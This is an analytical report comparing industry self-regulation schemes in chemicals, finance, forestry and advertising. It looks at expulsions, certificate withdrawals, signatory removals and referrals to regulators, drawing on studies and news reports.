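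They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equaled roughly four years of lost progress. The exact size is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version with fewer plants, found no average difference in most of its tests and an increase of 7 to 9 percent in several. Neither version found that members' plants polluted less on average.

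One possible reason why joining an environmental programme would increase pollution is that membership reassures the authorities. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that participants had fewer planned government inspections than non-participants, and possibly more lenient ones. A company that expects less scrutiny, and knows that its association has never expelled anyone, has less reason to spend money on cutting emissions.

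The results for accidents were much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that participation prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent. Matching participating plants with similar ones outside the programme gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even on that estimate, participation saved $180 million a year.

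The difference between accidents and pollution probably comes from who is harmed. An explosion injures a company's own workers, wrecks its equipment and puts its name in the news. Routine emissions within legal limits do very little of this. Sharing safety methods may therefore be enough to prevent accidents, because companies already want to avoid them. Cutting emissions that the law allows costs money and mostly benefits other people, so the absence of a penalty matters more.

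The association relied on its own figures to show that the programme worked. Partridge recalls that the panel saw statistics showing large falls in accidents and toxic releases, and he had no reason to doubt them. But these falls alone cannot show that Responsible Care caused them. King and Lenox found that toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry, including companies that never joined.

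A better defence is that all these studies cover the programme before outside audits became compulsory. Two later studies used data from 1996 to 2010 to compare members with non-members before and after that change. In the published version of their paper on third-party certification, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) looked at 821 plants and found no discernible effect of the audits on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic looked at 1,136 plants and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed small improvements, but the audits do not appear to have had a large effect.

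The audits may have changed little because they certified only that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress towards them. The standard required no particular level of emissions, so a company with modest goals and good records could pass. About half the members had also been through the earlier optional review by 2000, so an outside check was new to fewer companies.

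## Signatory lists in finance: removal for not reporting, and departures

A financial firm joins a signatory list by signing a set of principles, and its name then appears on a public website. Its main duty is to report once a year on what it is doing about the principles. If it reports and pays its fee, it normally stays on the list. Signatories are rarely visited by anyone from outside, whereas an audit of a chemical company involves such a visit even if it covers only the management system.

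The body that runs a signatory list can easily spot a missing report, an overdue fee, or an answer in which a firm admits it has no policy. Because firms write their own reports, the body will usually learn of bad conduct from a newspaper or a court, if at all.

### Seven removals from the Principles for Responsible Investment

PRI began in 2006 with UN backing. According to BusinessLIVE's *UN-backed responsible investment group cuts five investors from list* (2020), fund managers increasingly needed a place on its list to win business from pension schemes. This gave PRI more to take away than most voluntary bodies have, but it also gave investors a reason to sign without meaning it. In an interview for IR Impact's *Maintaining responsible investment standards* (2018), PRI admitted it had "known for some time" that some investors were signing up with no real commitment.

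PRI announced in 2016 that it would remove such signatories, and in 2018 it put 165 of them on a watch list. IPE reported that about 50 were left by June 2019. In September 2020 PRI removed five of the ten signatories it had meant to remove, and the other five kept their places by appealing. It removed two more in 2023 and none in 2024. PRI (2025) announced that it would remove none in 2025 either.

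The seven ranged from a Dutch fund with $40 million to Great Lakes Advisors, an American manager with $10.5 billion. Together they managed about $17 billion. All of PRI's signatories managed $139.6 trillion in March 2025, more than 8,000 times as much. This pattern could arise because PRI was afraid of losing its largest members, or because any firm with a compliance department can easily satisfy the rule.

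PRI's guidance also makes removal easy to avoid. PRI typically removes a signatory only if it never made contact during the two years of engagement, made no progress, or showed no sign of working on improvements. An investor that replies to PRI and drafts a policy is therefore unlikely to be removed.

Weak practice is only one of three grounds for removal. The other two are failing to report and failing to pay the annual fee. i3 Invest gives PRI's figures for the year to March 2020, just before the first removals for weak practice:

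| Why signatories left PRI, April 2019 to March 2020 | Number |
|---|---|
| Chose to leave | 65 |
| Merged with or bought by another signatory | 38 |
| Ceased to exist | 11 |
| Removed for not reporting | 13 |
| Removed for weak practice | 0 |

Of the 127 signatories that left PRI, 65 left by choice, and PRI removed one in ten. Some of the 65 may have been on the watch list and left before the board could vote on them.

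Departures have since more than tripled, though the list has also grown a lot. According to PRI's *Annual Report 2025*, 429 signatories left in the year to March 2025, or 8.2 percent of the total. In the 2024 reporting round, PRI found that 109 signatories did not meet its minimum requirements, and 87 of them had engaged with it by April 2025.

PRI's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2025) attributes the shrinking list to investors that joined in a rush in 2022. Many of them chose to leave rather than write their first report. PRI has therefore almost certainly lost more signatories to the reporting duty than to its minimum requirements. The duty probably helps against adverse selection, because an investor that signed only to improve its reputation has little reason to do the paperwork.

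The paperwork is light for signatories that stay. Users spent an average of 67 minutes in the reporting tool in 2024, down from 104 the year before, and 77 percent of signatories found all their previous answers already filled in. Prefilling is convenient, but it also makes it easy to repeat an answer that is no longer true.

PRI conceded after the 2020 removals that its requirements needed to rise, but it has since required less reporting. In 2024 it made reports optional for signatories that had met the requirements in 2023, and the share of eligible investors that reported fell from 78 to 65 percent. An investor that met the requirements in 2023 and then disbanded its responsible-investment team could have gone unnoticed for a year. According to Smith and Riedl (2026), in *The 2026 PRI Reporting Window Closes 29 July*, PRI will also stop publishing the answers that break down signatories'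 assets, which leaves outsiders less to check.

PRI has a financial reason to accommodate its signatories, since fees made up 77 percent of its revenue in 2024–25 and its accounts list the loss of signatories among its main risks. Signatories had also asked for a lighter process, which could in principle leave them more time for their investments.

### Thousands of removals from the UN Global Compact

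The UN Global Compact has removed far more participants than PRI has, mostly for missing reports. It first used its removal policy in January 2008, when it dropped 394 companies, and it had dropped another 236 by the time of a later announcement on CSRwire. Larsen (2015), in *The delisting dilemma*, counted more than 13,000 private-sector participants over the Compact's lifetime, of which more than a third had gone, leaving 8,300 active.

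Rasche (2016), in *UN Global Compact Silently Expels More than 2,300 Non-Business Participants*, compared two monthly bulletins and found that almost 43 percent of the charities, associations and other non-business participants had also disappeared between them, apparently because they had not filed a report that the Compact requires every two years.

The Compact's total of departures has since reached 20,671. An earlier version of the list had 16,095 names, all with failure to report as the reason. A researcher could sort the current total by reason by going through participants' individual profiles, which have an entry for it. The entry for one Dutch foundation, for example, is "Other reason related to Integrity".

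The UN Global Compact rarely removes companies for poor conduct because it does not look for misconduct. Its *Integrity Measures Policy* states that it has neither the mandate nor the resources to monitor participants' performance. When someone accuses a company of serious abuse, the Compact screens out frivolous complaints and asks the company to reply to the accuser. As a last resort, it can remove the company for the abuse itself, once the company has admitted the abuse or a court or similar body has found it guilty. It also reserves a broader right to remove a company whose presence harms the Compact's reputation.

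A company that misses the July reporting deadline and still hasn't reported by 31 December is removed from the Compact the next day. Failing to report therefore carries a more certain penalty than being accused of using forced labour, which the Compact's principles forbid.

Volkswagen, a participant since 2002, was not formally expelled even after it emerged in 2015 that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Volkswagen Group says "the company was encouraged to withdraw" that November. It resigned under pressure, as companies in the chemical industry had, and later rejoined. Leaving was of some disadvantage to Volkswagen, which describes participation as an important criterion for investors in its shares and bonds.

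### How the Net-Zero Banking Alliance lost its largest members

Banks that joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance made a more demanding promise. They committed to bring the emissions from their operations and lending to net zero by 2050, removing as much carbon from the atmosphere as they put in. They also had to align their financing with limiting global warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius, according to the Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*. The alliance started in 2021 and grew to nearly 150 banks with more than 40 percent of the world's banking assets, Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025) reported.

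The alliance began losing members in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election on a promise to expand oil and gas production, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Six large American banks left, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, as did Canadian and Japanese banks. Some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

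In April 2025 the alliance issued guidance that gave banks more flexibility, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025), but well-known banks kept leaving. On 27 August the steering group asked the remaining members to vote on replacing the alliance with published guidance that any bank could use. They agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October.

It is unclear whether the alliance ever removed a bank for breaking its rules, but the threat of removal could not have stopped these departures. By late 2024, membership exposed large American banks to political attack and possibly to lawsuits, so expulsion would have been almost a benefit to them.

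The banks that left did not necessarily want to lend more to oil companies. A bank can resign to avoid a lawsuit and still keep its climate targets. Departures continued after the rules were loosened, which suggests that the rules were not the main complaint. But many banks did not keep their targets. *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (Sustainability Online, October 2026) reported that leading banks were weakening their net-zero commitments and in some cases dropping them.

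Fund managers had a similar alliance, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative. It suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left, according to ESG Dive (2025). PRI lost 429 signatories in a year but kept operating. Which signatories leave seems to matter more than how many, which is a problem for any pledge that depends on a few large firms, including AI developers' pledges.

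### Whether reporting improves conduct

Defenders of signatory lists can fairly object that expulsions are the wrong measure. The UN Global Compact's *Business application handbook* describes the initiative as a platform for continuous improvement, public accountability, learning and dialogue. On this view, a weak signatory that stays and reports is better than one that leaves and reports nothing. A published report does at least give critics a claim to check. Critics object that a company can use its link to the UN to look respectable, which they call "bluewashing", after the UN's blue flag. Georg Kell, then head of the Compact, told Deen (2010), in *Bluewashing Has Become a Very Risky Business*, that the practice had become dangerous for companies.

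Some evidence supports the defenders. PRI received 3,051 reports in 2024, and signatories filed 1,627 of them voluntarily. People also use the reports. The website that holds them had more than 41,000 visits in the week of publication. Among the largest multinationals, Compact participants are significantly more likely than other companies to reply when the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaign group, asks them to respond to allegations of abuse.

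The evidence of gradual improvement is weaker. PRI reports that the share of signatories with a climate policy rose from 65 to 69 percent between 2023 and 2024, and the share with human rights guidelines from 56 to 64 percent. But reporting became optional for many signatories in 2024, so the figures for the two years cover different groups of investors. If investors with better policies were more likely to report, the percentages could have risen without any investor changing its policy. The figures also measure only whether investors have policies, and an investor can adopt a human rights guideline without selling any shares.

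Research on companies' conduct is less favourable. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the firm?*, asked whether norms and shared learning can stop members of a programme from shirking when it has no monitoring or enforcement. They compared the human rights and environmental records of American companies inside and outside the Compact. Members did worse than non-members on the costly and fundamental measures, and better only on more superficial ones. Some of the gap may reflect which companies joined, although Berliner and Prakash tried to correct for this.

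These findings are consistent, since replying to a campaign group and publishing a policy both take fairly little effort. Companies seem to do what the Compact makes visible and neglect the more demanding work that it doesn't check. A United Nations review of the Compact found that its annual reports did not adequately monitor or verify whether companies followed the principles, and called for more transparent handling of complaints. Under a policy last updated in March 2024, the Compact still asks everyone involved in a complaint to make no public statement until the matter is resolved, unless the company admits the abuse or a court or similar body finds it guilty.

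## Forestry: expelled members and withdrawn certificates

The American Forest & Paper Association, which represents timber and paper companies, expelled 15 members in 1996. The chemical distributors' association, by comparison, terminated 12 memberships in roughly the first decade of its code.

The forestry association had much the same reputation problem as the chemical industry. Around 1990 the heads of the largest companies commissioned opinion research, and Nash reports that about 55 percent of respondents thought the industry did not practise sustainable forestry. In 1994 the association adopted the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), a code that covers replanting, water quality, wildlife and the size of clear-cuts. Members had 1995 to put it into practice, and from 1996 they had to follow it to keep their membership.

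The American Forest & Paper Association's own timeline, in *Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) Program* (1999), records the 15 expulsions and ten resignations by companies that cited SFI as a reason. Those 25 departures equal about an eighth of the roughly 200 members the association had in 1999. The association also suspended one member in 1997 and three in 1998, and terminated one membership in 1999.

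### Why the association expelled them

The timeline gives no names or reasons, but the members were probably expelled for refusing to take part, because the expulsions came in the year the code became compulsory. The association was also unlikely to expel a member that signed up and filed its reports but logged badly, because it had little means of detecting bad logging. Members reported on themselves once a year, and outside verification didn't exist until 1998, when it was optional. BuildingGreen's *AF&PA Loses Members Over Sustainable Forestry* (1996) reported that the association was being criticized for this lack of independent certification.

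The expelled companies were probably not among the industry's largest landowners. In 1999 the association's members still owned about 90 percent of the country's industrial timberland, so all the companies outside it, including any of the 25 that had not rejoined, together owned about a tenth. Some of the expelled companies could still have been large sawmill businesses, since members made 84 percent of the country's paper but only half of its solid wood products.

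Strictness did not obviously hurt the association. It reports that new companies joined in 1997 and cited SFI as a reason, but it doesn't say how many.

### What changed when SFI became a separate scheme

SFI moved away from the association in stages. From 1998 non-member companies could take part under licence, and ten had done so by the end of 1999. A separate non-profit, the Sustainable Forestry Board, took over the content of the standard. *The SFI® Standard & the SFB* (Banzhaf, 2004) describes a board of 15, with five seats each for environmental groups, industry and other interests. SFI, Inc. later ran the scheme.

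The association then stopped requiring SFI. According to Architect, a magazine for the building trade, members with forests had only to follow a "credible" programme, and the association did not favour one scheme over another. A company could therefore lose its SFI certificate without also being expelled from an association of its competitors.

Outsiders could now ask for that penalty over how a company treated forests, which was probably not the issue in the 1996 expulsions. In December 2006 the Natural Resources Council of Maine argued that Plum Creek Timber should lose its SFI certification for breaking the state's forestry laws, BuildingGreen reported. The Seattle Audubon Society accused Weyerhaeuser, another very large landowner, of harming northern spotted owls.

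### The comparison of four trade programmes

*Industry self-regulation and adverse selection*, a 2003 article by Lenox and Nash, compares SFI with three other trade association programmes to see whether programmes without a threat of expulsion attract the more polluting firms. The other three are Responsible Care, the chemical distributors' programme and a textile programme called Encouraging Environmental Excellence.

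Nash's survey shows how differently the four treated their members around 2000. The forestry and distributors' associations had both expelled companies, though only the distributors required an outside audit. Responsible Care relied on peer pressure. The textile association's programme was voluntary, and about a third of its members joined. They only had to describe their efforts, and nobody verified the descriptions.

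According to Lenox's summary, the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members. Responsible Care had no such history and generally attracted dirtier firms, although Lenox notes that a few larger and cleaner companies also joined.

Four cases are too few to show that expulsions made the difference. If two of the four programmes had attracted cleaner firms for reasons unrelated to expulsion, there would still be a one-in-six chance that they were the two with expulsions.

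The programmes also differed in other ways that could explain the result. Distributors faced audits and demanding suppliers, so a careless distributor had several reasons not to join. Textile firms tended to join because they sold to brands such as Levi's and The Gap, which had their own codes. If the forestry association expelled companies for refusing to take part, a heavy polluter could have avoided expulsion by filling in the forms. The comparison is better evidence of a correlation between expulsions and cleaner memberships than of the threat of expulsion keeping polluters out.

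### Losing a certificate and losing FSC altogether

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) leaves most punishment to auditors. A company that wants to use the FSC label pays a certifier, an independent auditing firm, to inspect the company's forests or factories. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. FSC wrote in its *Company Response* (2026), a reply to questions from the campaign group Earthsight, that certifiers are responsible for these decisions. FSC follows up reported problems through them and, where relevant, through ASI, the organisation that accredits them.

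In answers about corruption in Ukraine, which Earthsight published with its own comments, FSC said that a proven offence by a certificate holder leads to suspension or termination of the certificate. But withdrawing a certificate affects only the operations it covers.

Disassociation, by contrast, is FSC's own decision, and it can punish a corporate group for conduct in places that no FSC auditor has visited. To decide which companies belong to a group, FSC looks mainly at majority ownership for conduct before 2023 and at actual control for later conduct. The newer test makes it harder for an owner to distance itself from a destructive business.

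Expulsion or the loss of a certificate hurts a company less if it can use a different label. *Direct targeting as an NGO political strategy*, a study of why American forestry firms tended to choose SFI over FSC, suggests that the firms wanted to keep control. European firms adopted FSC much more widely, so an American company probably had less to lose by leaving FSC than a European one did.

### How FSC expelled Schweighofer and took it back

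The Austrian company Holzindustrie Schweighofer ran large sawmills in Romania. In 2015 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, secretly recorded the company's senior managers accepting illegally logged timber, and thousands of people protested, according to OCCRP's *Eastern Europe's Biggest Wood Processor Demanded Free Timber From Suppliers For Years*. That November the conservation group WWF Germany filed a complaint with FSC.

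FSC appointed a panel in March 2016, and the panel reported in October. FSC's public record of the case, *Holzindustrie Schweighofer*, reproduces the main findings. The panel found "clear and convincing evidence" that Schweighofer had bought timber from illegal sources, and that its bonuses indirectly encouraged suppliers to cut more than allowed. It called the company's timber accounts "mistake ridden, sloppy and misleading".

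The panel recommended disassociation from Schweighofer and every other company its owner controlled, but the board chose probation. The company could keep selling FSC-labelled products for about two months while it drew up a plan to correct its faults, according to Eco-Business' *FSC puts timber processor on probation after 'scathing' investigation*. The board credited the company with recently improving its checks on suppliers.

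New allegations arrived in January 2017, and in February the board ended the probation and disassociated from the company. FSC (2018) said it could not sensibly investigate a company while supervising its probation, and that the risk of more illegal timber had become "intolerable". According to FSC's announcement, Schweighofer accepted the decision and ended its certificates itself.

The second investigation found no further violations. The board had therefore refused to disassociate despite evidence its own panel considered convincing, then did so after allegations that investigators could not confirm. The first panel's findings still justified disassociation, but the delay suggests that the board was reluctant to use its heaviest penalty until holding back became embarrassing.

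Under a procedure that took effect in January 2021, a panel of experts makes decisions that FSC's board used to make (FSC, 2021). But the board still has the final say on disassociation, so it could reject a recommendation like the one it received in 2016.

To return, Schweighofer had to meet conditions that FSC developed with a working group of Romanian and international representatives. The company had to:

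- trace its logs back to the place in the forest where they were cut;
- pay for an independent review of land it had acquired, and compensate the lawful owners where necessary;
- contribute to a fund for social and environmental projects in Romania;
- reimburse FSC for the cost of investigating it.

The company, by then called HS Timber Group, told FSC in September 2020 that it was ready for inspection. FSC chose the inspector, Soil Association Certification, after an open call for proposals. Its auditors planned to visit 22 of the company's 692 Romanian suppliers and four of the 19 in Ukraine. They found no major failures and four minor ones, such as incomplete staff training. After a further check on timber from Slovakia, Poland and Belarus, FSC ended the disassociation in November 2021. It had lasted four years and nine months. HS Timber could then apply for new certificates, but did not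 get the old ones back.

### Which companies are still excluded

The table shows where six disassociated groups stood in 2026.

| Company group | FSC cut ties | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia Pulp and Paper (APP) | October 2007 | Still excluded; remedy process under way in January |
| Danzer | May 2013 | Readmitted in August 2014 |
| APRIL | August 2013 | Still excluded; remedy process suspended |
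| Dalhoff Larsen and Horneman (DLH) | February 2015 | Readmitted, at first on probation |
| Schweighofer (HS Timber) | February 2017 | Readmitted in November 2021 |
| Korindo | 2021 | Excluded; not on FSC's January list of remedy cases |

The three European groups returned, while the three groups with their main forest operations in Indonesia did not. European timber traders may have depended more on buyers who wanted the label. The Indonesian groups also had far more to repair, since they had to account for decades of forest clearance and land disputes.

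FSC has excluded APP, one of the world's largest paper companies, for 19 years. The exclusion predates the Policy for Association, whose main elements FSC says its board approved in July 2009. In May 2024, APP signed an agreement to start a remedy process, according to FSC's *Asia Pulp and Paper (APP)*. FSC later suspended the process and then resumed it. Eco-Business' *Forest Stewardship Council lifts suspension of Asia Pulp & Paper* reports that campaign groups said FSC had rushed, because it had not finished investigating which other forestry companies belonged to members of the Wijaya family. The groups also wanted FSC to revoke the certificates of Domtar, a paper company.

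APRIL, another Indonesian pulp and paper group, tried to leave FSC before it could be judged. Greenpeace, WWF Indonesia and the Rainforest Action Network complained about APRIL to FSC in May 2013. In June APRIL announced that it was withdrawing from certification because of "concerns about the FSC's Policy for Association" (Lesprom Network, *FSC ends association with the APRIL Group*, 2013). FSC disassociated from it in August anyway. Members of PRI and the American Chemistry Council avoided a recorded expulsion by resigning, but APRIL did not, and it now has to complete a remedy process before it can return to FSC.

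That process began in November 2023. FSC suspended it in September 2025 after a violent incident at Toba Pulp Lestari, a company in the group. On 28 May 2026, APRIL announced new rules for buying wood. As FSC (2026) understands the announcement, APRIL plans to buy from companies that reportedly cleared natural forest after 2020, the latest date FSC allows. FSC therefore kept the suspension in place, even though APRIL met its conditions on the Toba Pulp Lestari incident in June.

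Korindo, a palm oil and timber group, faced allegations of deforestation and human rights abuses in the Indonesian region of Papua. In August 2020 FSC said that, because of the pandemic, it would lack the resources to investigate Korindo and another Indonesian group, Djarum, until later that year. According to *Pressure on FSC to address transparency and conflict of interest concerns* (2020), Grant Rosoman, a Greenpeace adviser, asked why FSC still had the capacity to work on APRIL's return. FSC's *Remedy Cases* lists only APRIL and APP, so Korindo does not appear to have begun a formal process for returning to FSC.

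### Auditors who depend on the firms they inspect

Whether FSC detects and punishes a breach in certified operations depends largely on the certifier, which is paid by the company it inspects. A certifier that withdraws a certificate loses a client, and a company that expects a strict audit can hire another certifier next time. Most of the damage that a lenient certifier does to FSC's reputation falls on other certifiers and their clients. ASI supervises certifiers and can penalize leniency, but only if it notices it.

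Critics point to companies that kept their certificates despite a bad public record. Earthsight investigated Samise, a timber company that had received fines totalling more than €1.2 million and a criminal conviction. A certifier could have found both without undercover work. In 2023 Samise's timber reached the Netherlands although the authorities had suspended all its operations. Its FSC certificate nevertheless remained valid for most of the three years Earthsight examined.

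A certifier can also go unpunished when its client is punished. FSC removed DLH, a Danish timber trader, for buying illegal timber from Liberia. DLH had relied on an export certificate that was supposed to guarantee legal origin, issued by a company owned by an FSC-accredited certifier. Preferred by Nature, a non-profit that itself certifies forests, objected that FSC punished DLH and all its affiliates but not the certifier. FSC has a technical defence, because the export certificate was not part of its system, but the same certifier was still certifying other companies' wood under FSC's name.

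FSC disputes the broader charge that its label is unreliable. In Lesprom Network's *FSC defends integrity amid criticism, cites blockchain tracing and 2024 Eurasia probe*, FSC called claims of widespread fraud outdated and unsupported by verified evidence. It cited a new digital system for tracing wood through the supply chain and an investigation in Europe and Asia that had led it to block several certificate holders.

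FSC could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing and paying the auditors itself and recovering the cost from companies. It did something close to this for Schweighofer's return, when it selected the inspector and made the company reimburse some of the costs. The inspector, Soil Association Certification, still had a commercial interest in the label's success in Romania because it managed 209 other FSC certificates there, although it signed a declaration that it had no conflict of interest concerning HS Timber.

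Campaign groups, not certifiers, started the cases against Schweighofer, APRIL and Danzer, so a company's risk of disassociation depends partly on whether Greenpeace or WWF is interested in it. A firm that destroys forest in a country with few campaigners or journalists probably faces a much lower risk.

Some of this dependence on outsiders is unavoidable, because the policy covers operations that certifiers have no contract to inspect. DLH's Liberian logs, for example, were not certified and never entered FSC-labelled products. FSC would often not learn of such conduct without outside complaints. But the need for outside complaints does not explain why Samise kept its certificate, because checking a certified company's legal record is part of a certifier's job.

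### Whether disassociated companies changed

The clearest improvement was at Danzer, a wood company with logging operations in central Africa. In 2011 its subsidiary SIFORCO was involved in a conflict with the community of Yalisika in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where violence broke out between local people and the authorities. Greenpeace complained, and an FSC panel unanimously recommended disassociation, according to Lesprom Network's *FSC disassociates from the Danzer Group* (2013). FSC disassociated from the parent company even though Danzer had already sold SIFORCO.

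The Forest Peoples Programme, which defends the rights of people who live in forests, checked whether Danzer had met the conditions for return. Nelson and Kipalu (2014), in *Final report to FSC to document the verification of the conditions*, drew on visits to SIFORCO and to IFO, another logging business across the border in the Republic of Congo, and recommended readmitting Danzer immediately if it committed to further measures. TTJ reported that the board instead insisted that Danzer finish the work before readmission.

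FSC readmitted Danzer in August 2014, after only 15 months. Nelson said in TTJ's *FSC reassociates with Danzer Group* that Danzer's changes set "a new benchmark" for certified logging companies in the Congo Basin. This praise is fairly strong evidence because it came from a group that had good reason to be critical and had visited the sites. IFO later won certification for 1.16 million hectares of forest.

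The evidence on HS Timber is more mixed. Since April 2017, two months after disassociation, it has tracked log deliveries to its Romanian mills by GPS. Inspectors also found that it had suspended six suppliers in 2020 because of press reports about them. The company, then called Schweighofer, lacked reliable controls of this kind when the panel examined it in 2016. But it was also under pressure from protesters and Romanian prosecutors, so the changes cannot be credited to FSC alone.

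Campaigners doubted that the changes went far enough. EIA said the company had failed to control its high-risk suppliers. WWF, whose complaint had started the case, pointed to an open criminal investigation in Romania and an unresolved complaint under European timber law (WWF-CEE, *HS ends disassociation with FSC*). Neither proves wrongdoing after 2017. The lack of convictions does not clear the company either, because Romanian authorities closed most of at least five earlier inquiries after the time limit for prosecution had expired (OCCRP, *Romanian Authorities Investigate HS Timber Employees in Alleged Tax Scheme*).

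Long exclusion seems to have achieved less in Indonesia. APP promised in 2013 to end deforestation, but campaign groups calculate that an area the size of New York City has since been cleared in the concessions of its suppliers or of companies linked to it. Earthsight's *FSC must terminate negotiations with paper giant APRIL* made similar accusations against companies linked to RGE, the business group that includes APRIL, and named PT Mayawana Persada as the worst example. APRIL replied in its *Statement on Earthsight Article* (2024) that its policy ruled out deforestation anywhere in its supply chain. Less than two years later, according to FSC, APRIL planned to buy wood from companies including PT Mayawana Persada.

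Disassociation appears to influence companies mainly because they want to be readmitted. Danzer and HS Timber made their best-documented changes to meet conditions for readmission, and APRIL's promise to refuse wood from land cleared after 2015 was an important reason why FSC agreed to talk to it. When APRIL decided in 2026 to relax that rule, FSC had already expelled it and could only delay its readmission further.

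## Advertising: published rulings, referral to regulators and suspension

Bodies that judge advertisements, such as the National Advertising Division (NAD) in the United States, rarely expel anyone, because the companies they judge often are not members. In Britain, the Committees of Advertising Practice (CAP) write the advertising code and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) applies it. According to the ASA, CAP's members are trade associations, not individual advertisers, so CAP cannot expel an advertiser. Expulsion would also do little for the people an advertisement misled, since the advertisement could keep running.

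These bodies therefore depend on others to give their rulings consequences. Customers and rivals may read the ruling, a television network or website may refuse the advertisement, and a regulator may take the advertiser to court.

### Verizon's complaint about T-Mobile

A dispute between two American phone companies shows how NAD's procedure works and how long an advertiser can prolong it. T-Mobile advertised that families who switched to it could save 20 percent compared with "the other big guys". Verizon complained to NAD. According to BBB National Programs, NAD found that the claimed saving included fees for other companies' streaming services and applied only to customers who bought three lines at a particular tier. In May 2025, NAD recommended that T-Mobile drop the claim.

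T-Mobile appealed to the National Advertising Review Board, which sided with NAD. T-Mobile said it disagreed but would comply. Verizon then complained that the revised advertisements gave the same misleading impression, and in October the board recommended further changes, which T-Mobile again agreed to make. In the next version, T-Mobile promised that customers could "save up to 20%", with the disclaimer "By getting built-in benefits they leave out."

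Verizon called these changes "superficial, cosmetic tweaks" and asked for a second compliance review. T-Mobile replied that it had acted in good faith, had withdrawn several advertisements, and was now making a materially different claim. The board disagreed, finding the disclaimer unclear and concluding that T-Mobile had made no genuine attempt to comply, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Finds T-Mobile Failed to Comply with Panel Recommendations* (2026).

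The board decided to refer T-Mobile to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). T-Mobile then said it would ask NAD to reopen the case and look at new evidence, which apparently put the referral on hold. Android Authority (2026) reported that Verizon went to court instead in February 2026.

By then, T-Mobile had twice promised to comply. Both promises would have counted as successes in a tally of advertisers that agree to follow NAD's decisions.

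### AT&T's lawsuit against NAD's parent

In another case from the same industry, AT&T, which has a large legal budget, resisted NAD. In October 2025 it ran an advertisement that added up NAD's past findings against T-Mobile. NAD's procedures forbid companies from using its findings in promotional material, so NAD demanded that AT&T take the advertisement down (BBB National Programs, 2025).

AT&T sued, arguing that it had never signed anything that bound it to NAD's rules and that the First Amendment protected the advertisement. It also alleged that NAD's accusations had led several television networks to pull the advertisement, according to MediaPost's *NAD Retracts Demand That AT&T Pull Ad Criticizing T-Mobile*. If so, NAD's pressure worked on those networks even though NAD has no power to stop a broadcast.

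In December NAD withdrew its demand and said that it no longer opposed networks airing the advertisement, and AT&T dropped the suit. Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit* (2025) reported that a T-Mobile spokesperson suggested AT&T had threatened to bury a small non-profit in "endless, expensive litigation". T-Mobile was not neutral, and NAD may have decided that its legal case was weak. Either way, other large advertisers now know that NAD has backed down after a lawsuit.

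The suit also disrupted a separate case, in which AT&T had complained about T-Mobile's claims for its 5G network. T-Mobile refused to take part, saying it could not safely share confidential information in a proceeding AT&T had started. NAD responded by announcing a referral to the FTC and state attorneys general.

### How often advertisers refuse, and what the FTC does

NAD closed 143 cases in 2025, a tenth more than the year before, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). Competitors brought 106, NAD opened 34 through its own monitoring, public interest groups brought three, and individual consumers brought none.

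NAD found the challenged claims fully supported in only six cases. In another 86, the advertiser changed or dropped at least some of its claims, or NAD recommended that it do so. The appeal board upheld NAD in all eight appeals it decided.

Twelve of the 143 cases ended in referral to the government. Eight of these were among the 119 new cases. The other four were among the 24 cases in which NAD or the appeal board reviewed whether an advertiser had obeyed an earlier decision, a rate of one in six. The 92 percent of all cases that ended without a referral include cases where NAD cleared the advertiser, cases it closed without a decision, and cases where nobody has checked whether the advertiser kept its promise, so that figure is not a compliance rate.

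The most useful count of what the FTC does with referrals comes from BBB National Programs' *FTC Stats On NAD Referrals* (2019).

| Outcome of closed referrals | 2015–16 | 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser returned to NAD | 9 | 4 |
| Advertiser changed or dropped its claims | 5 | 9 |
| FTC investigated, then took no further action | 1 | 2 |
| FTC took no action | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 19 | 19 |

BBB National Programs counts 15 of the 19 referrals in each period as resolved, or 79 percent. A stricter count, limited to cases in which the advertiser went back to NAD or changed its advertising, gives 27 of the 38 referrals across both periods, or 71 percent. Both counts leave out cases that were still open or outside the FTC's jurisdiction. An NAD lawyer wrote the article to persuade advertisers to cooperate, but anyone can check the figures against the underlying letters, which are public.

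Most advertisers that gave in did so without a lawsuit. NAD referred Conair in May 2018 for calling its Cuisinart line "The Most Trusted Name in the Kitchen", and Conair had dropped the claim by July. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a company called The Coldest Water agreed to cooperate with NAD about a month after its referral, once the FTC had contacted it. A letter or call from a federal agency seems to be enough for many companies, presumably because they can't be sure the agency won't take further action.

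A referral sometimes leads to enforcement. NAD referred Coorga Nutraceuticals to the FTC in December 2013 over a supplement that was supposed to reverse grey hair. The FTC sued in 2015, and in September 2016, nearly three years after the referral, it announced that the defendants would pay $391,335.

The FTC also declines to act against some advertisers. In 2020 it took no action against ConsumerTrack, which had refused to answer a complaint that its offer of a free credit score hid the need for a subscription. Frankfurt Kurnit reported that the FTC's reasons included "resource allocation and enforcement priorities". The same year, according to Mondaq, the FTC took no action against Mask, LLC, a skincare company that had rejected NAD's recommendations.

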